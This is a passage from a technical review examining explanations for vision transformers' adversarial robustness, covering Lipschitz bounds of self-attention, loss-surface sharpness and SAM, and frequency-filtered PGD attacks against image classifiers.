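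Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured something closer to the smoothness explanation in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They studied how stable the input gradient is, because many methods for explaining a model's decision rely on it. For each image, they searched for a small perturbation that turned the gradient as far as possible, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. Their score is the distance between the original and perturbed gradients, after scaling both to length one, minus the penalty. A low score means that the gradient keeps its direction, and in that sense the surface is less curved.

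With ordinary training, ViT-B/16 scored 0.11 and ResNet50 scored 0.61. If we ignore the penalty, these correspond to turns of about 6 and 36 degrees. This is the clearest evidence in these studies for a smoother transformer. It conflicts with Kim and colleagues' result, but the settings were very different. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and gave the ViT ReLU activations instead of its usual GELU. The ViT's accuracy was only 67%, ten points below the ResNet's. A transformer that has learned less from a small dataset may have a simpler response for that reason alone.

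The two studies' findings on activation functions also conflict. Kim and colleagues found more turning with GELU than with ReLU, while Mehrpanah and colleagues reduced the ResNet50's score from 0.61 to 0.10 by training it with a smoother activation than ReLU. Both findings could be right because the studies used different measures. A smooth activation bends the features gradually everywhere, but it also removes the sudden jumps in slope that can turn a ReLU network's gradient over a very short distance.

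Mehrpanah and colleagues also closed the gap without changing the architecture. When they raised the learning rate to near the highest value at which training stays stable, the ResNet50, still using ReLU, scored 0.10, about the same as the ordinary ViT, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

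## Does the mathematics of self-attention imply smoothness?

A stronger form of the smoothness explanation would hold that the attention formula itself guarantees a gentle response to small changes in the input, regardless of training. This has some appeal because each output of a self-attention layer is a weighted average of the values, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. But the output can still move between those limits very quickly, so we need its derivative to find out how fast it changes.

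### The two parts of the derivative

Suppose that the tokens are single numbers x₁, …, xₙ and that the query, key and value weights all equal one. The output for token i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢxₖ)

A change in xᵢ affects this output in two ways. The average includes xᵢ itself, so the output moves by a share Pᵢᵢ of the change. But xᵢ also helps to set the attention weights. If it rises by a small amount t, the score of every other token j rises by t·xⱼ, so weight moves towards tokens with large values and away from tokens with small ones. Adding up these shifts gives roughly t times the variance of the tokens, calculated with the attention weights as probabilities. The exact derivative is

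∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + Varᵢ + Pᵢᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term comes from the averaging, and the other two come from the change in the weights. The last term arises because token i also attends to itself, and it vanishes when xᵢ is zero. Real tokens are vectors, so a covariance matrix multiplied by learned weights replaces the variance.

Now let the tokens be 0, c and −c. All of the first token's scores are zero, so each weight is 1/3, the output is zero and the variance is 2c²/3. Therefore

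∂f₁/∂x₁ = 1/3 + 2c²/3

The slope is 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10. Averaging adds only 1/3 to the slope in both cases. With c = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8.

The same layer is almost flat at a nearby input. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, the token with value 10 gets more than 99.9% of the attention weight, and the slope falls from 67 to about 0.009. The layer's parameters are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from its formula alone how smooth it will be on a given image.

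### No limit over all inputs

The example contains the main idea of a theorem in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020), which proves that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. If one token is zero, it attends equally to all the others, and the derivative of its output includes their variance, which grows without bound as they spread further apart. The result holds for every p-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms, and adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not change it.

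They also designed a form of attention that does have a global constant. It scores each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to produce both. In the example above, the slope becomes about 1.4 for c = 1 and 1.0 for c = 10, because distant tokens now get almost no weight and their spread no longer matters. On character-level language modelling, this attention performed about as well as the standard kind. With a fixed learning rate, it also trained at 18 layers, while standard attention failed to train beyond 10. They did not test it against adversarial examples.

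The theorem refutes the claim that attention is smooth by construction, but it does not show that ViTs are steep in practice. The proof requires tokens of unlimited size, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs are always bounded.

### Bounded inputs and the number of tokens

For tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived the limit

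Lip ≤ √3 ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices, including the usual scaling. The norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the other quantities stay the same, the limit grows with the square root of n. Halving the patch width of a ViT gives four times as many patches and so roughly doubles the limit.

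The square root arises when one token attracts most of the attention from all the others. A change in that token's value then appears in nearly every output, and n equal changes have a combined Euclidean length √n times that of one. Gu and colleagues' patch attack and Patch-Fool are designed to create much the same situation. At the other extreme, if all the tokens are identical and V leaves them unchanged, the local constant is exactly 1 for any number of tokens.

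Castin and colleagues also measured local constants in BERT, a transformer for text, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. The constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens on ordinary text, and as the square root on sequences they built to be difficult. At those rates, the constant for the 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16 would be about 3.7 or 14 times that for a single token. The constant can therefore be much smaller on real inputs than in the worst case, though the study did not take these measurements on images or compare a ViT with a ResNet.

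### What layer normalisation changes

A ViT applies layer normalisation before each attention layer. This step subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Every token then lies on an ellipsoid whose size depends on the learned weights, not the image. This fixes R, so attention inside a trained ViT does have a finite Lipschitz constant.

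A finite bound can still be large. Before the learned scaling, a normalised token in ViT-B has 768 entries and a length of about 27.7. Even if V and A both had norm one, Castin and colleagues' formula would give a bound of about 37,000 on how many times a single attention head can amplify a change. An actual head may amplify changes far less, but the formula does not guarantee that.

Layer normalisation can also be steep. It divides by the standard deviation, so it greatly amplifies small changes to a token whose entries are nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but if this constant is one millionth, changes can still be amplified by a factor of about 1,000.

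### Attention that is split between two tokens

The bound by Castin and colleagues depends on the size of the tokens and weights but not on where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that does:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

J is the derivative of the attention head at one input. X contains the tokens, and P contains the attention weights, with row Pᵢ for token i. The matrix M is the derivative of softmax, which measures how easily the weights change. The two terms in brackets correspond to the averaging and the change in weights in the scalar example.

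They proved that the norm of M is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row. This bound is largest, at 0.5, when two tokens split the attention equally, because a small change in the scores can then shift attention from one to the other. It is close to zero when one token has almost all the weight. When 196 tokens share the weight equally, it is about 0.005, a hundredth of the maximum.

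Neither extreme is safe in every respect. If all the tokens attend to the same one, the second term nearly vanishes, but ‖P‖ rises to √n. With uniform attention, ‖P‖ is only 1. This smaller norm may help explain why spreading the attention weights more evenly made Gu and colleagues' transformers more robust to patches.

Yudin and colleagues tested their bounds on ViT-L, a large ViT. Averaged across its heads and layers, their estimate of the norm of M was 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. Their bound on the whole attention derivative was also considerably tighter than earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet images. But they did not measure a convolutional network, so the tighter bound cannot show that ViT-L is smoother than one.

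They then fine-tuned a ViT-B with a penalty on this sensitivity. The penalty reduced the average norm of the derivative of the whole network after the patch embedding, and made the model somewhat more robust. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 18.9% under four-step PGD at four grey levels, and from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack at two grey levels. Clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. On Imagenette, a version of the penalty that favours spreading attention over at least 30 tokens raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to 10.6%.

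The sensitivity of attention therefore affects robustness, but a model with less sensitive attention still fails on about nine images in ten under perturbations of two grey levels. Robustness is also only loosely related to the size of the derivative. Specformer, an earlier method that penalises the norms of the query, key and value matrices, barely changed the average derivative in these tests, yet one setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 to 3.05%.

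### Convolution has a computable norm

A convolution also computes weighted sums, but its weights do not depend on the image, so its derivative is the same everywhere and has no counterpart to the variance term. The Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer is the norm of this fixed linear map, which a computer can estimate by repeatedly applying the convolution and its transpose. For example, a one-dimensional kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels has norm 1. A kernel with weights −1, 2 and −1 has norm 4, because it multiplies a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by four.

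The activation functions between the layers also have known constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, and a residual block has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the layers inside it. An ordinary ResNet therefore has a finite global constant. If such guarantees determined which network was more robust, we would expect convolutional networks to be more robust than transformers.

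These limits do not decide the question, partly because they are so loose. Suppose one layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the two norms is 100, but together the layers leave both features unchanged. The product is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for convolutional and fully connected networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. A difference between the limits for a ViT and a ResNet might therefore mostly reflect how much each limit overestimates.

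Even exact constants would not be enough to rank trained networks, because doubling the logits doubles the constant but leaves robustness unchanged. The constant matters only relative to the margin M. If M changes by at most K times the Euclidean length of a perturbation, no perturbation shorter than M/K can change the answer. At a radius of 0.001, that length is at most 0.39, so a model with a margin of 5 would need K below about 13 to guarantee its answer. The worst-case limit for one attention head can be thousands of times larger.

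A global Lipschitz constant also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs. Near real photographs, the model's measured response depends heavily on training and on the direction in which the input changes.

### Designs that enforce a bound

A designer can make the bound useful by changing the network. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, divided the attention scores by a quantity computed from the input, which gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant even if the tokens are large.

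LipShiFT, which Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) introduced in *LIPSHIFT*, does not use dot-product attention. It builds on ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that exchanges information by shifting some feature channels to neighbouring positions. This shifting does not amplify the values. Menon and colleagues also replaced the normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and GELU with an activation function whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. During training, the loss function uses the network's Lipschitz bound to push the margins high enough for a robustness guarantee.

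The table compares LipShiFT with other models that have such guarantees. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the bound rules out any adversarial example within the radius. CertViT is a transformer with distance-based attention, and the two LiResNets are convolutional. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images.

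| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, extra generated images | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | not reported |
| LiResNet, extra generated images | 82.1 / 70.0 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
| CHORD LiResNet, extra generated images | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

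The radius is a Euclidean length of 36/255. On a CIFAR image, this allows every pixel value to change by about 0.65 grey levels, or fewer values to change by more. The true robust accuracy at this radius is at least as high as the certified figure.

LipShiFT has far higher certified accuracy than CertViT, though its clean accuracy on CIFAR is slightly lower. Part of the reason may be that the Lipschitz constant of distance-based attention depends on input size, which Menon and colleagues say makes a tight bound hard to obtain. But the two models were also trained differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of attention alone.

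The best convolutional network in the table has 49 million weights, the same as LipShiFT, and its certified accuracy is about 13 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 14 points higher on CIFAR-100 when both use extra images. Menon and colleagues class LipShiFT as a transformer, but it has no attention and relies on local shifts and convolutions. Its results show that designers can get useful guarantees by removing the parts that are hard to bound, but they are no evidence that an ordinary ViT is smooth.

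### The Hopfield argument

In an appendix, Shao and colleagues turn to a different mathematical idea, the similarity between attention and a modern Hopfield network. A Hopfield network is a kind of memory that stores patterns and repairs a damaged one by moving it towards a stored match. In the modern version, if the stored patterns are x₁, …, xₙ and the current state is ξ, the next state is

ξ_new = Σⱼ pⱼ xⱼ, with p = softmax(β x₁·ξ, …, β xₙ·ξ)

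where β controls how strongly the memory favours the best match. This is attention with ξ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. The attraction of the comparison is that a layer which works like this might pull a slightly perturbed token back to where it belongs and so undo part of an attack.

The update can shrink or amplify small errors, depending on where the token starts. Suppose the memory stores only the numbers 3 and −3, with β = 1. The update is then ξ_new = 3 tanh(3ξ). Near ξ = 3 its slope is less than one millionth, so the memory removes small errors almost completely. At ξ = 0, halfway between the patterns, the variance term raises the slope to 9 and the memory amplifies small errors. An attacker can look for images that put tokens near such points.

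A ViT also differs from this memory in ways that weaken the argument. A Hopfield network's stored patterns stay fixed while it repairs the state, but in self-attention the patterns come from the same image as the query, so an attacker can change both. Each attention layer makes only one update, with separate matrices for keys and values, so it need not return a token to any earlier state. The layer then adds its output to the original token, which carries the perturbation forward even if attention has filtered it out.

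The measured robustness of different designs does not fit the argument well either. Swin uses attention but did far worse under AutoAttack than MLP-Mixer, which does not use attention. Islam and colleagues also found that an attack has a large effect in a ViT's last few layers, though the effect should be small there if the repair had succeeded.

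## What do loss surfaces over the weights show?

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, so a network has one weight loss surface, the average loss over the training set. An attack uses the same loss but holds the weights fixed and changes one image, so each image has its own input loss surface. For a ViT-B/16, the weight surface has about 87 million dimensions and an input surface has about 150,000.

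Papers use the term "loss landscape" both for the loss over a model's weights and for the loss around an input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, uses it for a ResNet-18's loss around an input image. Two early studies of transformers use it for the loss over the weights, and they disagree about whether a transformer's surface is sharp or flat. Neither result directly tests the smoothness explanation, which is about how the loss changes with the input.

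### Sharp minima and flat ones

Both studies measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, taken here with respect to the weights instead of the pixel values.

In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained three networks from scratch on ImageNet, altering the images only by random crops and flips. They estimated the largest eigenvalue on a tenth of the training images. They also averaged the loss over 1,000 draws of random noise added to the weights. The last column gives the eigenvalue after training with SAM.

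| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss | Loss after weight noise | Largest eigenvalue with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 42.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 20.9 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 1644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 22.5 |

The ViT's minimum is about four times as sharp as the ResNet's, and the Mixer's about nine times. The paper describes these differences as "orders of magnitude", which its numbers don't support. Attention does not seem to be the main source of the sharpness. The largest eigenvalue was 179.8 for the self-attention weights, 281.4 for the per-token networks and 300.4 for the first layer, which maps patches to tokens. When Chen and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, the eigenvalue for the whole network rose to 1236.2.

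Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared ViT-Ti, a very small ViT, with a ResNet-50, mostly on CIFAR-100, and trained both for 300 epochs with AdamW and DeiT's strong augmentation. For each batch of 16 images they computed the five largest eigenvalues, then pooled the results into a spectrum. The ViT's eigenvalues were smaller than the ResNet's, but more of them were negative. A negative eigenvalue means the surface curves downwards in some direction and so is not convex, which Park and Kim argue makes ViTs hard to train on small datasets. They show the spectra only as plots and give no single figure to compare with 738.8. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) describes the ViT surface they found as more non-convex but smoother.

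Park and Kim also found some evidence that attention itself is responsible. When they replaced some of a ResNet-50's convolutional blocks with local attention, its large eigenvalues shrank early in training. In a ViT, doubling the number of attention heads reduced the average positive eigenvalue by about a third.

### How both can be right

The two studies compared different networks on different datasets, and only Park and Kim used the same optimiser for both architectures. Chen and colleagues trained the ResNet with stochastic gradient descent for 90 epochs and the ViT with AdamW for 300. Such training settings strongly affect measured curvature. When they raised the ViT's weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.2 to 0.5, its largest eigenvalue rose from 507 to 2,251 while its accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 74.7%. That change is as large as the difference between the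 ResNet and the ViT.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, strong augmentation made the ViT's loss surface sharper in its worst direction but flatter on average. It more than doubled the largest eigenvalue, to 1659.3, but cut the loss after weight noise from 6.66 to 1.23. Park and Kim warn that measuring sharpness on clean images, without the penalty on large weights, can mislead, because training minimises the loss on augmented images with the penalty included. They therefore measured the sharpness of that loss instead. The penalty probably matters little here, since it adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, but the choice of images could matter more.

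The two studies could rank the networks differently just because they combined images differently. Suppose a ResNet's loss has a curvature of 10 on each of two batches, but in perpendicular directions, while a ViT's has a curvature of 8 on both batches in the same direction. Park and Kim measured curvature batch by batch, which would make the ResNet sharper, at 10 against 8. Chen and colleagues' method is closer to averaging the loss over both batches, which would make the ViT sharper, with its curvature still at 8 and the ResNet's down to 5 in each direction. Neither study checked whether real networks differ in this way.

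Sharpness can change even when the network's outputs do not. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output the same but divides the curvature with respect to the doubled weights by four. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a similar example for the last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so no probability changes, yet a flatness measure that two recent papers relied on can grow without limit. Adversarial robustness depends only on the function the network computes, so raw sharpness over the weights cannot determine it.

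### From weights to inputs

There is still a reason to expect some connection. SAM's objective is to

minimise over w the maximum of L(w + e) over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the average training loss and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst e exactly is too hard, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the steepest uphill direction,

ê = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at w + ê and uses it to update the original w, which roughly doubles the computation per update. Adversarial training has the same form, except that the inner maximum is over changes to the images instead of the weights.

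In the first layer, a change of weights can imitate a change of input. Suppose that this layer computes z = Wx and that the rest of the network receives only z. Adding δ to the image changes z by Wδ, and adding a matrix E to the weights changes it by Ex. The two changes are the same if Ex = Wδ. The smallest matrix that achieves this is

E = W δ xᵀ / ‖x‖²

and its size is

‖E‖ = ‖Wδ‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

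So if the loss on this image stays low for every change to W of size up to ρ, it also stays low for every change to the image of length up to ρ‖x‖ / ‖W‖.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived the corresponding result for gradients. If f is the network's output, then

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

The factor ‖W‖ solves the rescaling problem. Doubling W and halving the next layer halves the weight gradient and doubles ‖W‖, so the bound stays the same. They also showed that, for a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared weight gradient. A flat minimum therefore guarantees small input gradients at the training images, as long as ‖W‖ is not too large and no image is too close to zero. In their experiments with a small fully connected network and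 a VGG-11, solutions with smaller weight gradients had smaller input gradients.

### Where the argument stops

The derivation concerns one image, which is all an attacker needs, but SAM limits the average loss over a batch. Chen and colleagues computed ê on 32 images at a time. Even if no weight change in the neighbourhood raises the average loss on those images by more than 0.1, the loss on one image could rise by 3.2 while the losses on the other 31 stay the same.

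Weight sharing causes another problem. A ViT-B/16 applies the same W to all 196 patches, so a single E has to satisfy Exₚ = Wδₚ for every patch p. Each patch has 768 numbers, so such an E exists if the patches are linearly independent, but it may need to be very large if many patches look alike, as in a clear sky. A ResNet-50 applies its first kernels, which have 147 weights each, at 12,544 positions, and in general no E can satisfy that many conditions. The argument therefore applies better to a ViT's first layer than to a convolutional one. That might help explain why SAM affects the two differently, but these studies did not test it.

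Opazo found another gap in a published robustness guarantee based on flatness. The guarantee included only a curvature term, on the assumption that the slope is zero at a minimum. But only the average slope over the training set has to be zero there, and the slopes for individual images can be nonzero and cancel out. In an example with three training points, the guarantee underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. Opazo also changed the final features of five trained ResNets by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raised the loss most steeply. The missing slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term.

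The loss surface can also be nearly flat between a robust network and a vulnerable one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines networks that suddenly lose their robustness during adversarial training. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the current weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) concluded that flatness is clearly related to robustness only when it is measured on the loss for adversarial examples.

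### Does SAM make networks more robust?

In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the SAM-trained ViT-B/16 had 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, against 39.8% for the pre-trained one. At 0.005, the figures were 8.4% and 0.6%. The models also differed in training data, because the SAM-trained one used only ImageNet. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more pre-training data made ViTs more robust, so the comparison may understate SAM's benefit. Shao and colleagues tested no convolutional network trained with SAM, so their results don't show whether SAM helps transformers in particular.

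Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison, but only for adversarial training. They trained each network on adversarial examples with a radius of two grey levels, with and without SAM, and attacked it with ten-step PGD at the same radius. The "share kept" columns show accuracy under attack as a percentage of clean accuracy.

| Model | PGD accuracy without SAM (%) | With SAM (%) | Share kept without SAM (%) | With SAM (%) |
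|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 75 | 77 |
| ResNet-152 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 78 | 81 |
| ViT-S/16 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 73 | 79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 75 | 81 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 68 | 81 |

The ViTs gained 5 to 8 points and these two ResNets gained 1 to 2. ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose by 3.9 points, which matches about half of its gain, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. The three largest networks were almost equal by this measure afterward. The Mixer, which has no attention, gained the most. SAM seems to have made up for a weakness that the ViT and the Mixer had under this training recipe.

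An older method, adversarial weight perturbation, also combines the two kinds of perturbation. It searches for adversarial images and then for the small weight change that most increases the loss on them (*The Geometry of Robustness*, 2026). Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) added it to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.6 or 1.5 points, depending on the type of attack used in training. This fits the small gains that Chen and colleagues found for ResNets.

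Without adversarial training, however, SAM can make convolutional networks much more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ran AutoAttack with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 32/255, enough to change every pixel value by about 0.6 grey levels. Accuracy under attack was 11.4% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 25.4% with SAM, and clean accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.7%. Accuracy under attack was only 3.4% with Adam, so the choice of ordinary optimiser mattered too. Adversarial training at eight grey levels raised it to 52.4% but reduced clean accuracy to 58.3%.

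Zhang and colleagues also compared architectures on CIFAR-10. SAM raised accuracy under attack by 11.9 percentage points for a ResNet-18, 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a DeiT. The DeiT reached only 69% clean accuracy, so the comparison is a poor test of how SAM affects a well-trained transformer. The exact gains are also uncertain, since the paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8% for the same ResNet-18 setting. Still, the results contradict any general rule that convolutional networks benefit less from SAM than transformers do.

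The choice of ρ may explain part of the disagreement. For ordinary training, Chen and colleagues used the value that worked best for each architecture, 0.2 for ViT-B/16 and 0.02 for ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues found that the ResNet-18's robustness on CIFAR-10 kept improving as ρ increased to 0.4, although its clean accuracy peaked at 0.2. A ResNet tuned for clean accuracy may therefore miss much of the robustness that SAM could give it.

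Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect by the features that a network learns. They analysed a linear classifier with one reliable feature, which a small perturbation cannot reverse, and many weak features, which it can. Let R be the weight on the reliable feature divided by the total weight on the others. For small ρ, SAM changes this ratio to approximately

R_SAM ≈ R · (1 + ⅔ρ²)

With ρ = 0.1, the ratio rises by only 0.7%. Adversarial training multiplies the ratio by η / (η − ε), where η is the average strength of a weak feature, so the ratio doubles if η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The model is too simple to predict how much a deep network would gain. But if SAM works this way, the extra robustness of the SAM-trained ViT supports the feature explanation at least as much as the smoothness explanation.

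## Does weak inductive bias keep high-frequency features out?

The feature explanation, like Zhang and colleagues' account of SAM, distinguishes learned patterns that survive a small perturbation from those that do not. Shao and colleagues argue that small convolutional kernels pick up fine patterns, many of which predict the labels but are easy to reverse. A ViT has no small kernels, so they argue that it relies on these patterns less.

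The second step uses an idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if an attacker with radius ε can make that average negative:

average of y·f(x) > 0, but average of min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) < 0

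Suppose that every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard with a strength of half a grey level, and every dog photograph contains the reversed checkerboard. A detector for this pattern is always right on clean images, but an attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level can reverse its answer every time. If the classes instead differed by 40 grey levels in overall brightness, the same attacker could do almost nothing. The checkerboard is non-robust because it is faint, not because it is fine. Fine patterns are usually faint, because the power in natural photographs falls as frequency rises, roughly as 1/f according to Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*. High frequency is therefore a reasonable but imperfect proxy for non-robustness.

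The third step is the least secure. The first layer of ViT-B/16 turns the 768 pixel values of a patch into a token with 768 entries, so it can keep every detail. Nothing in the design excludes fine patterns. At most, the design makes a network less likely to learn them, and only tests of trained models can show whether it does.

### Filtering an attack by frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times its brightness rises and falls over a given distance. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of such waves. For one colour channel of N by N pixels, the strength of the wave with indices k and l is

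X(k, l) = c Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) cos(πk(2m + 1) / 2N) cos(πl(2n + 1) / 2N)

where c is a scaling factor that depends on k and l. The coefficient at k = l = 0 gives the average brightness. Index k stands for k/2 full waves across the image, so in a 224-pixel image the last index, 223, alternates almost from pixel to pixel. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

Shao and colleagues ran ordinary 40-step PGD, transformed the finished perturbation, set some of the coefficients to zero with a mask M, and transformed the rest back:

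x_filtered = x₀ + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x_pgd − x₀))

One mask kept the 32-by-32 block of lowest frequencies, and the other kept a 192-by-192 block of high frequencies. The table shows the remaining accuracy at two attack radii.

| Model | Clean | Low only, 0.001 | High only, 0.001 | Low only, 0.01 | High only, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 66.3 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
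| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 83.1 | 62.9 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 49.6 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 69.4 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet50, 940 million images | 81.2 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 71.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 75.0 | 47.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

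At a radius of 0.01, the high-frequency part of the attack leaves ViT-B/16 with 33.4% accuracy, a hybrid of the same transformer and a ResNet front end with 7.3%, and ResNet50-32x4d with 3.3%. The low-frequency part leaves them with 55.8%, 79.0% and 59.0%, so ViT-B/16 no longer leads. With 1,000 images, the three-point gap between ViT-B/16 and the ResNet is within sampling error, but the hybrid's lead is not.

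The feature explanation predicts this pattern, which also holds at 0.001, where the ViTs have their real advantage. There, the low-frequency part lowers every model's score by less than five points, while the high-frequency part leaves a gap of almost 19 points between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

### What the filter mixes together

Shao and colleagues filtered a perturbation that PGD had optimised over all frequencies at once. They did not search for the best perturbation within each band. To see why this matters, let ĝ and δ̂ be the cosine transforms of the loss gradient and the perturbation. For a small perturbation, the part in band B raises the loss by about

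Σ ĝₖδ̂ₖ, summed over the frequencies k in B

Each term multiplies the model's sensitivity at a frequency by the amount of perturbation PGD put there. The low-frequency remnant of a perturbation can therefore be harmless either because the model is insensitive to low frequencies or because PGD left almost nothing in that band. An attack optimised within the band, with a fixed Euclidean length r, would raise the loss by about r‖ĝ_B‖, where ĝ_B is the part of ĝ in the band. For a given r, this increase depends only on the model's sensitivity.

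The difference also appears in the results at larger radii. When the radius grew tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, accuracy against the low-frequency part rose from 59.0% to 61.5% for ResNet50-32x4d and barely changed for MLP-Mixer. An attacker who searched within the low band could not do worse with a larger radius.

The two bands also differ greatly in size, with 2% of the 50,176 coefficients in the low block and 73% in the high block. A perturbation with its energy spread evenly would keep about 14% of its length after the low-frequency filter and 86% after the high-frequency filter. The high-frequency test is therefore close to the full attack and should rank the models in nearly the same way. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy in the high band and accuracy under AutoAttack, both at 0.001, is 0.94. Shao and colleagues treat the high correlation as support for their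 explanation, but much of it results from the design of the test.

The remaining quarter of the coefficients is in neither band. If the high block fills the corner opposite the low one, as its size suggests, the excluded waves are fine in one direction and coarse in the other. They include straight vertical and horizontal lines, which are among the patterns that small kernels detect best. The "high" band also includes waves up to 14 pixels long, far wider than a three-by-three kernel.

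As their second piece of evidence, Shao and colleagues show feature maps from the networks' first blocks. The ResNets' maps contain clear edges and lines, while ViT-B/16's contain hardly any. However, to get maps of equal size, they fed the ResNets images 224 pixels wide and the ViTs images 1,792 pixels wide. At that scale, a patch 16 pixels wide covers a region that would be only two pixels wide in the 224-pixel image. Most patches are then nearly uniform, so we can infer little from the lack of edges about how the ViT processes an image of normal size.

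### Giving every model the same pattern

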